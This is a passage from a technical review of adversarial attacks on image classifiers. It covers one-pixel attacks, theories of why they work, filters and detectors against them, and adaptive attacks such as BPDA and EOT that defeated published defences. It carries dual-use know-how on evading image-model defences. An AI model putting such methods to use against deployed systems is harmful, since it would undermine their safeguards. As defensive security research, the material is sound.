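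If the theory holds for single pixels, a fresh network trained on one-pixel adversarial examples with the new labels should do better than chance on ordinary images. One-pixel changes should also often fool other networks, because networks trained on similar data would learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues did not repeat their experiment with one-pixel changes, and the evidence on whether such changes fool other networks is indirect. Cats and dogs were easy to confuse on several of Su and colleagues' networks, as shared features would suggest, but ships were unusually vulnerable on only some of them.

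### Objections to the feature account

Ilyas and colleagues accept that non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not exploit such features. These examples did not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them with the new labels did not learn to classify ordinary images. One-pixel examples could be of this kind, and would then be closer to faults in a particular network than to useful patterns in the data. Only repeating the relabelling experiment with one-pixel examples would settle this.

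Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a broader objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They ask whether a feature counts as real if only one way of learning can use it. Using Ilyas and colleagues' method, they built one set of images containing only the features an ordinary network uses and another containing only those an adversarially trained network uses. They then trained models by four methods. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three learn from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They tested the models from these three methods by training a simple linear classifier on top.

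They scored each set by dividing the accuracy it gave by the accuracy the same method achieved with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the non-robust images had scored 0.82 in Ilyas and colleagues' tests with labels, almost as high as the 0.85 for the robust images. With contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar descriptions to different versions of the same picture, the non-robust images scored 0.43 and the robust ones 0.79. The lowest scores across the four methods were 0.31 for the non-robust images and 0.79 for the robust ones. Adversarial examples made for a model trained by one method also rarely fooled models trained by another.

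Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular way of learning. This weakens the idea that the features capture something general about cats or ships. Much of the original account still holds, because the classifiers in the one-pixel studies learned from labels, and a shortcut that works for such classifiers is enough to make them vulnerable. The conclusion also implies that a one-pixel attack on an ordinary classifier should rarely work on a model that learned without labels.

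Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on the robust images produced a fairly robust network. Li and colleagues' second and more damaging finding was that such a network had limited robustness under AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks, and that models trained on the same images by the other methods had hardly any. Removing non-robust features from the data, as far as the method can, was therefore not enough to remove the weakness. Li and colleagues infer that the weakness comes from the models as well as the data.

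### Why a few values can reach any class

The explanations so far do not depend on how many pixels the attacker may change. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, base theirs on a property of L0 distance, which counts only how many values have changed. An attacker can therefore keep adjusting the same few values without increasing the L0 distance, whereas the Euclidean distance could keep growing.

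"A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance" argues that a network with m classes can usually be made to output any chosen class by changing about m input values.

1. Take the image to attack and any image of the target class. Draw a straight line between the two and record how the network's m scores change along it.
2. Choose m values in the first image that may change, and keep the rest fixed.
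3. Within the current linear piece of the network, work out how each of these values affects each score. Solve the resulting m equations to find changes that move the scores a little way along the recorded path.
4. When a unit switches on or off, work out the effects again and continue until the scores match those of the second image.

Suppose a network has two classes and the attacker may change two values, by a and b. The score for "cat" changes by −2a + b and the score for "dog" by a + b. To lower "cat" by 3 and raise "dog" by 3, the attacker solves the two equations to get a = 2 and b = 1. With ten classes there are ten equations in ten unknowns, which almost always have a solution. Shamir and colleagues add one more value because the search can otherwise get stuck at a point where a unit switches on or off.

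They tested the method on a small MNIST network with 95.72% accuracy. By changing the same 11 pixels in different ways, they turned a 7 into every other digit, with scores that matched those of a real example. They found no solution with ten pixels.

The worked example also shows the main objection, which is that a value on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot rise by 2. Shamir and colleagues assume that values can be as large or small as necessary, and they acknowledge that their analysis does not apply directly to images. They suggest that an attacker could compensate by changing more values by smaller amounts, but they do not quantify this trade-off.

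Eleven values correspond to about four colour pixels, so under the theory a four-pixel attack could reach any CIFAR-10 class if colour values had no limits. In Su and colleagues' tests with real colours, changing five pixels produced the chosen class in only 44% of attempts on the Kaggle images. The shortfall is probably due partly to the limit on colour values and partly to an imperfect search. For a network with 1,000 classes, the theory requires about 1,001 values, or 334 pixels. Sparse-RS fooled an ImageNet network on almost every photograph with only 50 pixels, because causing any wrong classification is much easier than matching a complete list of scores.

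Shamir and colleagues analyse changes to a single value in a simpler case, where m flat boundaries divide the space of images into regions. If the value can change without limit, which side of each boundary the image ends up on depends only on the sign of that value's weight. To reach a chosen region, all m signs must be right. If the signs are random, this happens for one value in 2ᵐ, so the image needs more than about 2ᵐ values for one of them to work. A CIFAR-10 image has enough values for 11 boundaries (2¹¹ = 2,048), but not for 12. With 20 boundaries, the image needs more than a million values if the attacker can change only one, but only about 250 if the attacker can change two.

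This fits the steep rise in success when an attacker can change a few pixels instead of one. It cannot predict the success rate of a one-pixel attack, because a pixel's colour values are limited to a fixed range and a trained network's weights are not random.

### A boundary close to every image

Two years later, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed a different explanation in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They begin by observing that natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Nearly all random combinations of pixels look like static. Real photographs lie on or near a surface, or manifold, with perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as many dimensions as the space around it.

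In their model, the decision boundary first moves very close to this surface during training. It then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side, passing just below the cats, for example, and just above the dogs. This is an easier way for a network to separate the classes than building a steep wall between them along the surface. As a result, the boundary lies a short distance from every image, in a direction that leads off the surface towards pictures that do not occur in nature.

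The model suggests another explanation for the relabelling experiment. If the first network's boundary lies a distance ε from each image, an adversarial example lies about ε beyond the boundary, or 2ε from the original image. A fresh network trained on these examples fits its boundary to the shifted images, then bends it back by ε to suit their new labels. The boundary ends up roughly where the first network's was, so the fresh network classifies ordinary images well. Shamir and his co-authors say that this does not necessarily contradict Ilyas and colleagues' account. Both accounts explain the result, so the experiment is not evidence for one over the other.

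The evidence for the two phases is clearest in small artificial examples, such as points along a line in a two-dimensional space, where the researchers could watch the boundary move. They also report supporting experiments on natural images. But the model covers two-class classifiers and uses Euclidean distance, so it does not apply directly to one-pixel attacks. For several classes, they suggest that each pair has its own boundary and that these boundaries extend from the surface in roughly perpendicular directions.

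A bright, isolated dot is rare in natural pictures, so changing one pixel probably moves an image off the surface, but in a poor direction for reaching the boundary. Shamir and his co-authors expect the shortest way to the boundary to look like faint noise spread over all the values. If that noise is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, turning a black pixel white moves the image 1.73 in total but only 3/√3,072 ≈ 0.054 towards the boundary. The attack would then succeed only if the boundary were closer than 0.054, which is about a ninth of the Euclidean limit of 0.5 that RobustBench uses.

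This is the linear example in geometric form, with the same factor of 32 between the two kinds of change. A boundary close to every image would make one-pixel attacks possible, but the model does not explain why a few pixels work and most do not. The calculation also treats the boundary as flat over the whole change. That may be reasonable for a step of 0.05 but is doubtful for one of 1.73, over which a dimpled boundary could curve towards the image or away from it.

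## Filters and detectors built against one-pixel attacks

A defender can remove an altered pixel without knowing why the network is sensitive to it. One-pixel attacks usually leave a dot whose colour differs sharply from its surroundings, and image-processing tools for removing such dots have long existed. Some defences clean every picture before it reaches the classifier, while others flag suspicious pictures. Several have reported success rates above 90%, but in the best-documented tests the attacker had designed the images to fool a classifier without the defence.

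### How a median filter removes a dot

A median filter replaces each value in an image with the median of the values around it. With a 3 by 3 window, it sorts the values of a pixel and its eight neighbours and takes the fifth. In a colour image, it does this separately for red, green and blue.

Suppose the centre pixel of a window has a value of 102, its neighbours range from 96 to 107, and an attacker turns the centre pixel white or black.

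| Centre pixel | The nine values in order | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 102 (original) | 96, 97, 98, 99, **101**, 102, 104, 105, 107 | 101 |
| 255 (white) | 96, 97, 98, 99, **101**, 104, 105, 107, 255 | 101 |
| 0 (black) | 0, 96, 97, 98, **99**, 101, 104, 105, 107 | 99 |

Changing one value can move the median only to the next value up or down in the sorted list, however extreme the new colour is. The altered pixel also belongs to the eight windows centred on its neighbours, where the same limit applies. In a smooth area the next value is always close to the original median, so the filter removes the altered pixel without leaving a visible trace.

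The protection weakens as the attacker changes more pixels in the same window. Four changed values can move the median to either end of the original list, 96 or 107 in this example. Five changed values form a majority, so an attacker who controls five neighbouring pixels can set the median to anything and put a dot of any colour into the filtered picture.

A single pixel can have a large effect at an edge. Suppose a window covers the outline of a white ship on dark water, with five values near 200 and four near 40. The median is about 200. If the attacker turns one of the bright pixels black, the dark values outnumber the bright ones and the median drops to about 40. The attacker cannot introduce a new colour this way but can shift the outline slightly.

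The filter also damages clean images. A vertical line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in a window, so the filter erases it. In a 32 by 32 image, a ship's mast or a bird's leg may be only one pixel wide.

### The median filter on CIFAR-10

In *Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Arvidsson, Al-Mashahedi and Boldt tested a 3 by 3 median filter on the three types of network that Su and colleagues had attacked. They used differential evolution to attack 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images on each network, then filtered the images that had fooled it and ran the network on them again. In a separate test, they added faint random noise to the same images instead.

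| Number of images | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 801 | 854 | 815 |
| Wrong after the attack | 358 | 382 | 527 |
| Correct again after the median filter | 203 | 242 | 364 |
| Correct again after random noise | 160 | 133 | 182 |

The filter restored the correct classification for 809 of the 1,267 successful attacks, or 64%. The attack was fairly strong. It fooled AllConv and NiN on 45% of the images they had classified correctly and VGG16 on 65%, while Su and colleagues had a success rate of about 30% on the same test set.

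The altered pixel was no longer visible in any of the filtered images, so it does not explain the failures. Arvidsson and colleagues suggest that blurring made the images harder for the networks to classify, especially where their confidence had been low to begin with. None of the networks had been trained on filtered images, and the researchers propose training on smoothed images next.

They did not measure how much the filter reduces accuracy on clean images. They noticed that it sometimes made the classifier wrong on images where the attack had failed, but they left these cases out, which makes the filter look better than it is. For AllConv, they count 646 images as correct with the filter in place, made up of 203 that it restored and 443 on which the attack had failed. A defender who cannot tell which images an attacker has altered must filter them all. If the filter caused errors on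 10% of those 443, the total would fall to about 602.

Random noise restored the correct classification for 37% of the images, even though it leaves the altered pixel in place. Some of these images probably lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any further change can bring them back across it.

Arvidsson and his co-authors also retrained the networks on altered copies of the training images. The best combination was an AllConv network trained on rotated, shifted and zoomed pictures, with the median filter in front of it. The attack fooled this network on 304 of the 841 images it had classified correctly, and the filter reduced that number to 83.

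### Comparing answers and compressing pictures

Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi published in 2018, uses a filter to detect attacks. The system runs the network on the picture it received and on a simplified version, then compares the probabilities. If they differ by more than a set threshold, the system flags the picture.

Suppose the network gives a picture 75% for dog, 20% for cat and 5% for frog. After a median filter is applied to the picture, the network gives 25%, 70% and 5%. The differences add up to 50 + 50 + 0 = 100 percentage points, out of a possible 200. The system flags the picture only if its threshold is below 100. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms, because the filter can change the network's output on a picture that nobody has attacked.

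Reducing the number of brightness levels from 256 to 8 removes faint changes spread over a whole image, but a pixel that an attack has turned from black to white stays white. A median filter works better against one-pixel attacks. It reversed 64% of the successful attacks on Arvidsson and colleagues' images, so a rule that flagged every change of label after filtering would have caught at least that share.

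JPEG compression weakens a single altered pixel by blurring it into a faint smudge, but choosing how strongly to compress is difficult. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Detection Mechanisms of One-Pixel Attack*, note that strong compression can greatly reduce the classifier's accuracy, while light compression gives little protection.

There is little evidence on how well JPEG compression works against one-pixel attacks. Morshed and colleagues include it in their table of one-pixel defences and report that a quality setting of 20 cut attack success to 12.5%, but that result is for the fast gradient sign method, which changes the whole image. An autoencoder for chest X-rays in the same table was also tested against a different attack, a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method. The table lists a tool called AESOP as a detector with a rate above 99%, although its full name, *Adjustable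 Exhaustive Search for One-Pixel Attacks*, describes a way of finding successful attacks.

### Repairing only part of the picture

Filtering a whole picture damages parts that the attacker never touched. A method that Tso and others published in 2020 therefore compares each pixel with its neighbours and replaces it only if the difference is too large. Arvidsson and colleagues report that the method protected 90% to 92% of images when the attacker had changed between 1 and 15 pixels. The 2020 tests used the CIFAR-10 dataset.

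The patch selection denoiser, from 2019, uses a neural network to estimate the clean image. Its training method, Noise2Noise, needs no clean pictures. The network is given one noisy copy of an image and trained to predict another copy with different noise. Since it cannot predict the noise, it learns to produce something close to the clean image. To filter a picture, the denoiser compares it with the network's output, one small area at a time, and replaces an area only if enough of the pixels there differ strongly.

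This method stopped 98.6% of one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10. Reports conflict on how it affects clean images. Arvidsson and colleagues say that it degrades images because it repairs all of them, attacked or not. Morshed and colleagues' table lists both altered clean images as a limitation and "maintains clean image integrity" as a notable result.

Husnoo and Anwar (2021), in *Do not get fooled*, take a more mathematical approach called robust principal component analysis. It treats the image as a grid of numbers, M, and splits it into a regular part, L, and a part with few non-zero entries, S. In its usual form, the method has to

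minimise ‖L‖* + λ‖S‖₁, subject to L + S = M.

The nuclear norm, ‖L‖*, is small when every row of L is a mix of the same few patterns. ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in S. An altered pixel breaks the pattern, so it should end up in S, and L becomes the repaired image. The accelerated proximal gradient algorithm finds the split. At each step, it adjusts L and S to match the image better, then shrinks both towards zero. It uses the direction of earlier steps to converge faster.

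The weight λ determines what counts as an error. If an attacker makes one pixel 200 levels brighter, leaving the change in L adds at most 200 to the total, while moving it to S adds 200λ. Moving it can therefore reduce the total only if λ is below 1. Morshed and colleagues give 0.5 as the best value, at which moving the change adds 100. If λ is too low, S also absorbs real details, such as an animal's eye, which is why they list manual tuning of λ among the method's drawbacks.

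Arvidsson and colleagues report a "restored accuracy" of 98.7% for tests with a LeNet network on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. LeNet is too simple to classify 98.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly even without an attack, so the figure is probably either the share of attacked images that the method repaired or a result for MNIST alone. They also say that the recovered images lose no quality.

### Attacking the picture a second time

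OPA2D, a 2021 system tested on CIFAR-10, detects a one-pixel attack by running another one. Its developers found that an attacked picture tends to return to its original label when attacked again. According to Arvidsson and colleagues, the system detected up to 100% of attacks and corrected 93% to 95%.

The reason may be that many attacked pictures lie only just across the decision boundary, so a second search has only a short way to go to bring them back. Su and colleagues' results on the original CIFAR-10 test set suggest this, because the networks were not very confident in their wrong answers. An attacker could make the second search harder by continuing the attack until the network was almost certain of the wrong answer.

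The method also takes a lot of computation if every incoming image needs a new search. Arvidsson and colleagues' search took about 14 seconds per image for each network on an older graphics card.

Morshed and colleagues give a much lower figure of 49.41% for "OPA2D detection". This is probably the share of people who noticed the altered pixel rather than the detector's success rate. The 81% they report elsewhere is probably the share who noticed an ordinary one-pixel attack, since OPA2D's attack was meant to be less visible.

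### Finding the pixel or flagging the picture

Wang and colleagues tried to identify the altered pixel in CIFAR-10 images classified by a VGG16 network. Their "trigger detection" method uses the network's gradients. For each class, it looks for a one-pixel change that would move images of every other class into that class, then picks out a class that needs an unusually small change. The method found the altered pixel in 9.1% of cases.

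Their other method, "candidate detection", needs only the network's probabilities. It uses differential evolution to find pixels that strongly affect the network's answer, and it counts as successful if the altered pixel is among them. With five candidates per picture, it succeeded in 30.1% of cases, compared with about 0.5% expected from five random guesses out of 1,024 pixels. Both methods are limited because the attack stops at a pixel that works, which may not be the one with the greatest effect.

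The experiment also assumes that every picture contains an altered pixel, so it does not test whether the methods can distinguish attacked pictures from clean ones.

ADNet, a detection network that Bennamoun and others designed for robots, distinguishes attacked images from clean ones. Its developers altered one, three or five pixels in half of their test images, and ADNet classified more than 90% of the images correctly on all three datasets. Attacks would be much rarer in practice. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial and ADNet misclassified 10% of both adversarial and clean images, it would raise about 110 false alarms for every attack it caught.

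### An autoencoder for tissue images

The Finnish group that attacked IBM's breast-cancer classifier also built a detector for such attacks. Alatalo, Sipola and Kokkonen (2022), in *Detecting One-Pixel Attacks Using Variational Autoencoders*, trained a network to compress ordinary tissue images and rebuild them. The encoder reduces the 12,288 colour values of a 64-by-64-pixel image to a probability distribution over 500 numbers. The decoder is trained to reproduce the image from a sample of this distribution.

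The autoencoder learns patterns that are common in tissue, such as pink and purple shapes. Training does little to teach it to reproduce a lone yellow pixel, so it leaves the pixel out of its reconstruction. A large difference between the image and its reconstruction may therefore indicate an attack.

Ordinary Euclidean distance would not show this difference clearly, because thousands of small reconstruction errors could hide one large error. Alatalo and his co-authors instead used the Minkowski distance,

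D(x, y) = (Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p = 7.

When p is 2, this is the Euclidean distance. Suppose the reconstruction is off by 0.02 in every colour value, and an altered pixel adds an error of 0.8 in each of its three colour values. The Euclidean distance rises from about 2.2 to 2.6, or 18%. With p = 7, the distance rises from 0.08 to 0.94, about twelve times its original value.

The detector flagged 7,993 (94%) of 8,484 images from the researchers' earlier attacks. Only 322 of these attacks had changed the classifier's answer, and the detector caught all 322. With no misses in that many cases, the true miss rate for successful attacks of this kind is probably below about 1%.

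Only 3.8% of the attacks succeeded. The test set probably had the same mix as the group's first study, in which most of the attacked images showed normal tissue and almost none of them changed class.

The results table covers only attacked images, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The paper does show one clean image that the detector wrongly flagged. Even a 1% rate could be a burden, since it would flag about 800 of the 80,725 patches of normal tissue in the group's first study.

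The detector may also depend on the altered pixel having an unusual colour. When the researchers tried it on photographs of cats, it reproduced the shapes quite well but got the colours badly wrong. It might therefore miss an altered pixel in a shade that is common in tissue.

### Testing pictures in batches

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), short for uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection, checks a group of recent query images for signs of an attack by comparing them with a reference set of clean images. For each image, it takes the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, which summarise the features the network has detected. It compares how widely these outputs vary within each set and how they respond to random noise, then combines the two comparisons into one score.

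To decide whether a score is unusually high, USAD pools the two sets, repeatedly splits the pool at random and calculates the score for each split. USAD flags the batch if the real score exceeds 95% of the random ones. It therefore wrongly flags about 5% of clean batches, which a stricter cutoff would reduce.

Earlier tests mainly compared the average outputs of the two sets and needed large batches. One such test detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images but only 59% of batches of 20. Zhou and colleagues report that USAD detected nearly all batches of ten when the attack could shift every colour value by up to 4/255. They also tested L-infinity limits from 1/255 to 8/255, L2 attacks, and batches in which as few as 20% of the images were adversarial. They say USAD withstood an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence.

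The result for shifts of 4/255 is weak evidence about one-pixel attacks, which change a few values by a large amount. A single altered picture in a batch of ten would also be only 10% of the batch, half the lowest share tested. USAD might be more useful while a black-box attacker is still searching, since differential evolution submits hundreds of nearly identical pictures in each generation. But Zhou and colleagues point out that harmless changes in the incoming pictures can trigger it too. An attacker could also spread the queries out or prepare the image on a private copy of the network.

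### When the attacker plans for the defence

An attacker who knows about a filter can include it in the search. Instead of reducing the margin on the altered picture x + e, the search reduces

margin(filter(x + e)).

A black-box attacker who queries the protected system adapts to the filter without knowing it exists, because the probabilities the system returns already reflect the filter's effect. Differential evolution needs no gradients, so the sorting step in a median filter does not hinder it.

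The filter would still make the search harder, because most isolated dots would have little effect. The attacker would probably have to use pixels at edges, or change five pixels in one window to create a dot that the filter doesn't remove.

Robust principal component analysis has a similar weakness. Suppose an attacker makes five pixels in the same row 100 levels brighter. With λ at 0.5, moving all five changes to S adds 0.5 × 500 = 250 to the total that the method minimizes. Leaving them in L adds at most 100 × √5 ≈ 224, because changes in a single row form a simple pattern. Removing all five together therefore no longer reduces the total.

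An attacker can try to avoid a detector by adding the detector's suspicion score to the quantity that the search minimises. Korpihalkola and colleagues did something similar when they penalised unusual colours in tissue images. Their attack succeeded far less often than the version without the penalty, although the two used different search settings. Having to avoid detection may therefore make a one-pixel attack much less effective, even when the attacker plans for it.

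Changing several pixels slightly could keep an attack below the thresholds of defences that detect large colour differences. Su and colleagues' five-pixel attack, which made smaller and less visible colour changes, still fooled CIFAR-10 networks on most images, but those networks had no defence.

Arvidsson and colleagues, Alatalo and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues used attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Arvidsson and colleagues and Morshed and colleagues also do not mention an attacker who knows the defence when they describe the patch selection denoiser, the proximal-gradient method and OPA2D. The closest evidence on such attackers comes from defences against larger changes to the image.

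*Divide, Denoise, and Defend against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes a defence that cuts a picture into overlapping patches and rebuilds each one from a dictionary of patterns. It finds the pattern that best matches the patch, subtracts it, and repeats this on the remainder a fixed number of times. The rebuilt patch contains only the chosen patterns, which removes much of the adversarial noise. The defence worked against attackers who did not have the dictionary but was weaker against those who did. Its developers then made it less predictable by using a random fifth of the patterns each time and choosing at random between the two best matches.

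In a patch attack, the attacker can choose every pixel within a small region, much like putting a sticker on the picture. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) reports that white-box attackers who took the pre-processing into account easily broke earlier defences against such attacks. A one-pixel attack is the smallest possible patch attack, but a larger patch can fill most of a filter's window, which a single pixel cannot.

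## Adaptive attacks and the defences they broke

Defences against one-pixel attacks have rarely been tested against attacks designed to break them. From 2016 onwards, researchers often ran such tests on defences against L-infinity and L2 changes, attacking published defences with full knowledge of how they worked. Most of these defences lost much or all of the robustness their developers had reported.

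*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defender has fixed every detail of the defence. The attacker may use any knowledge of the defence, limited only by the threat model. Any later change to the defence requires a new adaptive attack.

To support a claim of robustness, a defender has to show that no permitted attack works, so a single successful attack refutes it. Slowing the attacker down is not enough. Athalye and colleagues do not regard a network that takes ten seconds per image to fool as more robust than one that takes one second.

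Many of the broken defences shared a fault called gradient masking, in which a network still has adversarial examples but its gradients don't help find them. Attacks that follow the gradient fail, and the defender mistakes the failure for robustness. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure it that need little computation, because most existing tests show only whether masking is present.

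### How rounding hides the gradient

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to one decimal place before passing the image to the network, in order to wipe out small changes. To keep the arithmetic short, the image has only three colour values, a, b and c. The network computes the margin from the rounded values as

2a − 3b + c − 0.6.

The attacker may shift each value by up to 0.03, which is about 8/255.

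| | a | b | c | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.76 | |
| After rounding | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Altered image | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.73 | |
| After rounding | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

Raising a from 0.47 to 0.471 does not change the margin, because both values round to 0.5. The same is true of b and c, so all three slopes are zero and the fast gradient sign method leaves the image unchanged. But the altered image is within the limit, and the network misclassifies it. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same effect in networks that store their numbers in heavily rounded form. The derivative of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so the network appears to resist simple gradient attacks.

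In this example, rounding even helps the attacker. The margin falls by 0.6, whereas the same shifts without rounding would lower it by only 0.18, from 0.11 to −0.07. This is partly luck, since all three values lie near a rounding threshold, and a value of 0.51 would have rounded to the same value after the shift.

On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, rounding each value to steps of 0.1 hides the gradient but gives almost no protection. If the values are spread evenly between the rounding thresholds, a shift of 0.03 moves 30% of them across a threshold, and each of these changes by 0.1. The average change is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, the same as without rounding.

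### Two ways to recover a gradient

Athalye and colleagues get around steps such as rounding with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the protected network unchanged to get its scores, but computes the slopes in the backward pass as if the rounding were a smooth step with roughly the same output.

Rounding changes each value only slightly, so the simplest replacement is a step that does nothing. In the example, the slopes are then 2, −3 and 1. To reduce the margin, the attacker lowers a and c by 0.03 and raises b by 0.03, which gives the altered image in the table. For any network f behind a filter g that changes images only a little, the rule is

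gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x).

These slopes are approximate, so the attack may need more steps. The smooth replacement must also be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in the forward pass too, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

Attackers usually combine BPDA with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. After each step, PGD moves any value that has passed the limit back to it.

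If a defence randomly crops, resizes or adds noise to each picture, the gradient differs from one run to the next. Attackers can use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random choices. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

Suppose the slope for one colour value is −0.8 in 60% of runs and 0.6 in the other 40%. The average slope is −0.24, so the attacker should raise the value to reduce the margin. A single run would give the wrong direction 40% of the time, an average over ten runs about 17%, and an average over 100 runs less than 0.1%.

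Some defences clean an image by passing it repeatedly through a network, which can make the gradient vanish or explode during backpropagation. An attacker can avoid this problem by searching only among images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged.

### Signs of a masked gradient

Defenders can often detect misleading gradients themselves by comparing attacks whose ranking should be known in advance, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. An attack with many steps should succeed at least as often as one with a single step, and a white-box attack at least as often as a black-box one. Raising the limit on the perturbation should increase the number of successes, and an attack with no limit should always succeed. If 100,000 random changes include one that fools the network, but a gradient attack within the same limit finds none, the gradient is misleading.

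Masking can occur without an obvious cause such as rounding. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in networks whose parts were all differentiable. The paper also tested ensembles that choose one of several networks at random for each picture. Standard PGD without averaging worked well when the networks had only ordinary training, but it could fail when they were diverse.

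### Distillation and the ten detectors

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and others proposed in 2015, was an early defence that failed because of masking. They trained one network, then a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities instead of the plain labels. During training, they divided the logits by a constant called the temperature, which softens the probabilities, and afterwards they set it back to 1. They reported that distillation reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

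Training at a high temperature makes the network produce very large logits. At a temperature of 100, a margin between the top two logits that would have been 2 becomes about 200. The probability of the next-best class is then about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the computer stores it as zero. The gradient of the loss is also zero, so attacks that use it fail.

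In the paper that set out the three distance measures, Carlini and Wagner attacked the logits directly, because these still have useful gradients. They used one method for each distance measure, and their attacks succeeded on 100% of images, whether or not the network had been distilled. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes distillation as no longer a reliable defence on its own.

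In 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked ten recently proposed detectors of adversarial images. An adaptive attacker can treat "adversarial" as one more class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the attacker then has to alter the picture so that a wrong class scores higher than both the true class and the eleventh class, "adversarial". If the detector is a neural network, the attacker can use its gradient to work out what to change.

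*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which also summarises the later audits, reports that the attacks evaded all ten detectors. This result is a count of evaded detectors, not a fall in accuracy, so it does not show how much harder each detector made the attack.

### The defences at ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. One was a method of detecting adversarial examples that its developers had not intended as a complete defence. The researchers attacked each defence under the threat model in its own paper, so nobody could object that they had exceeded its limits.

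Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. The attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially. The table gives robust accuracy for six set-ups from the audit.

| Defence | Method | Images | Claimed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | the same, plus training on adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
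| Input transformations | compress the picture or rebuild it from clean patches, among others | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the picture's size and position | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the picture towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | trains on another network's adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

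Most of these figures are for attacks with an L-infinity limit of about 8/255. The limit was half that for attacks on cascade training, and attacks on the input transformations had an L2 limit.

Thermometer encoding is a more elaborate form of rounding. With ten levels, it turns a value of 0.66 into 1111110000, and small changes in the value usually leave these digits unchanged. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding in the forward pass but replaced each sudden jump with a gradual slope in the backward pass.

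The developers' own results had suggested that their white-box attack was weak. It left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples made for a different network reduced it to 67%. An attack with full access to the network should not have done worse than one made for another network. Adversarial training then compounded the problem, because the network learned from examples produced by this weak attack. Accuracy fell to 30% in the audit, below the 47% for adversarial training without the encoding.

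Random resizing and padding changes a picture of 299 by 299 pixels to one of 32 sizes and places it somewhere in a frame of 331 by 331, which gives 12,528 combinations. Its developers had dismissed a stronger attack that considered all of them as computationally impossible. EOT avoids trying them all by estimating the average gradient from a sample, and the resulting images also worked on combinations outside that sample. Athalye and colleagues made the network give their chosen wrong class for every image, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten runs.

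Stochastic activation pruning switches off some of the network's units at random. Its developers had tested it only against attacks that took a single step based on one random choice. An attack that averaged over ten random choices at each step reduced robust accuracy to zero. A separate detection method missed adversarial examples that the network classified with high confidence, even when the attacker had ignored the detector.

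The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the nearest picture a generative network can produce. Adversarial examples exist even among those pictures, so finding the nearest one exactly would give no protection. In practice, Defense-GAN's search does not always find it, which disrupted the attack and limited its success to 45% of the digits.

The two defences without masked gradients both used adversarial training, and the audit could not reduce the robustness their developers had claimed. However, *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) found that networks trained against a strong gradient attack can also learn to mask their gradients instead of becoming robust. This risk also matters for training against few-pixel changes.

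### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

After the 2018 audit, developers began to include adaptive attacks in their papers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences recently published at three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The defences used a wide range of strategies, and their developers had tried to test them adaptively, but the researchers got around every one.

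By then, developers had considered adaptive attackers, but they stopped testing too early or attacked the wrong part of their defence. Tramèr and colleagues found no single strategy that worked on all thirteen defences. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be tuned to each defence.

One of the defences, ME-Net, deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the picture from the rest. It had low robustness on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attack, although attacks on it produced changes that looked meaningful to people, which many researchers take as a sign of robustness.

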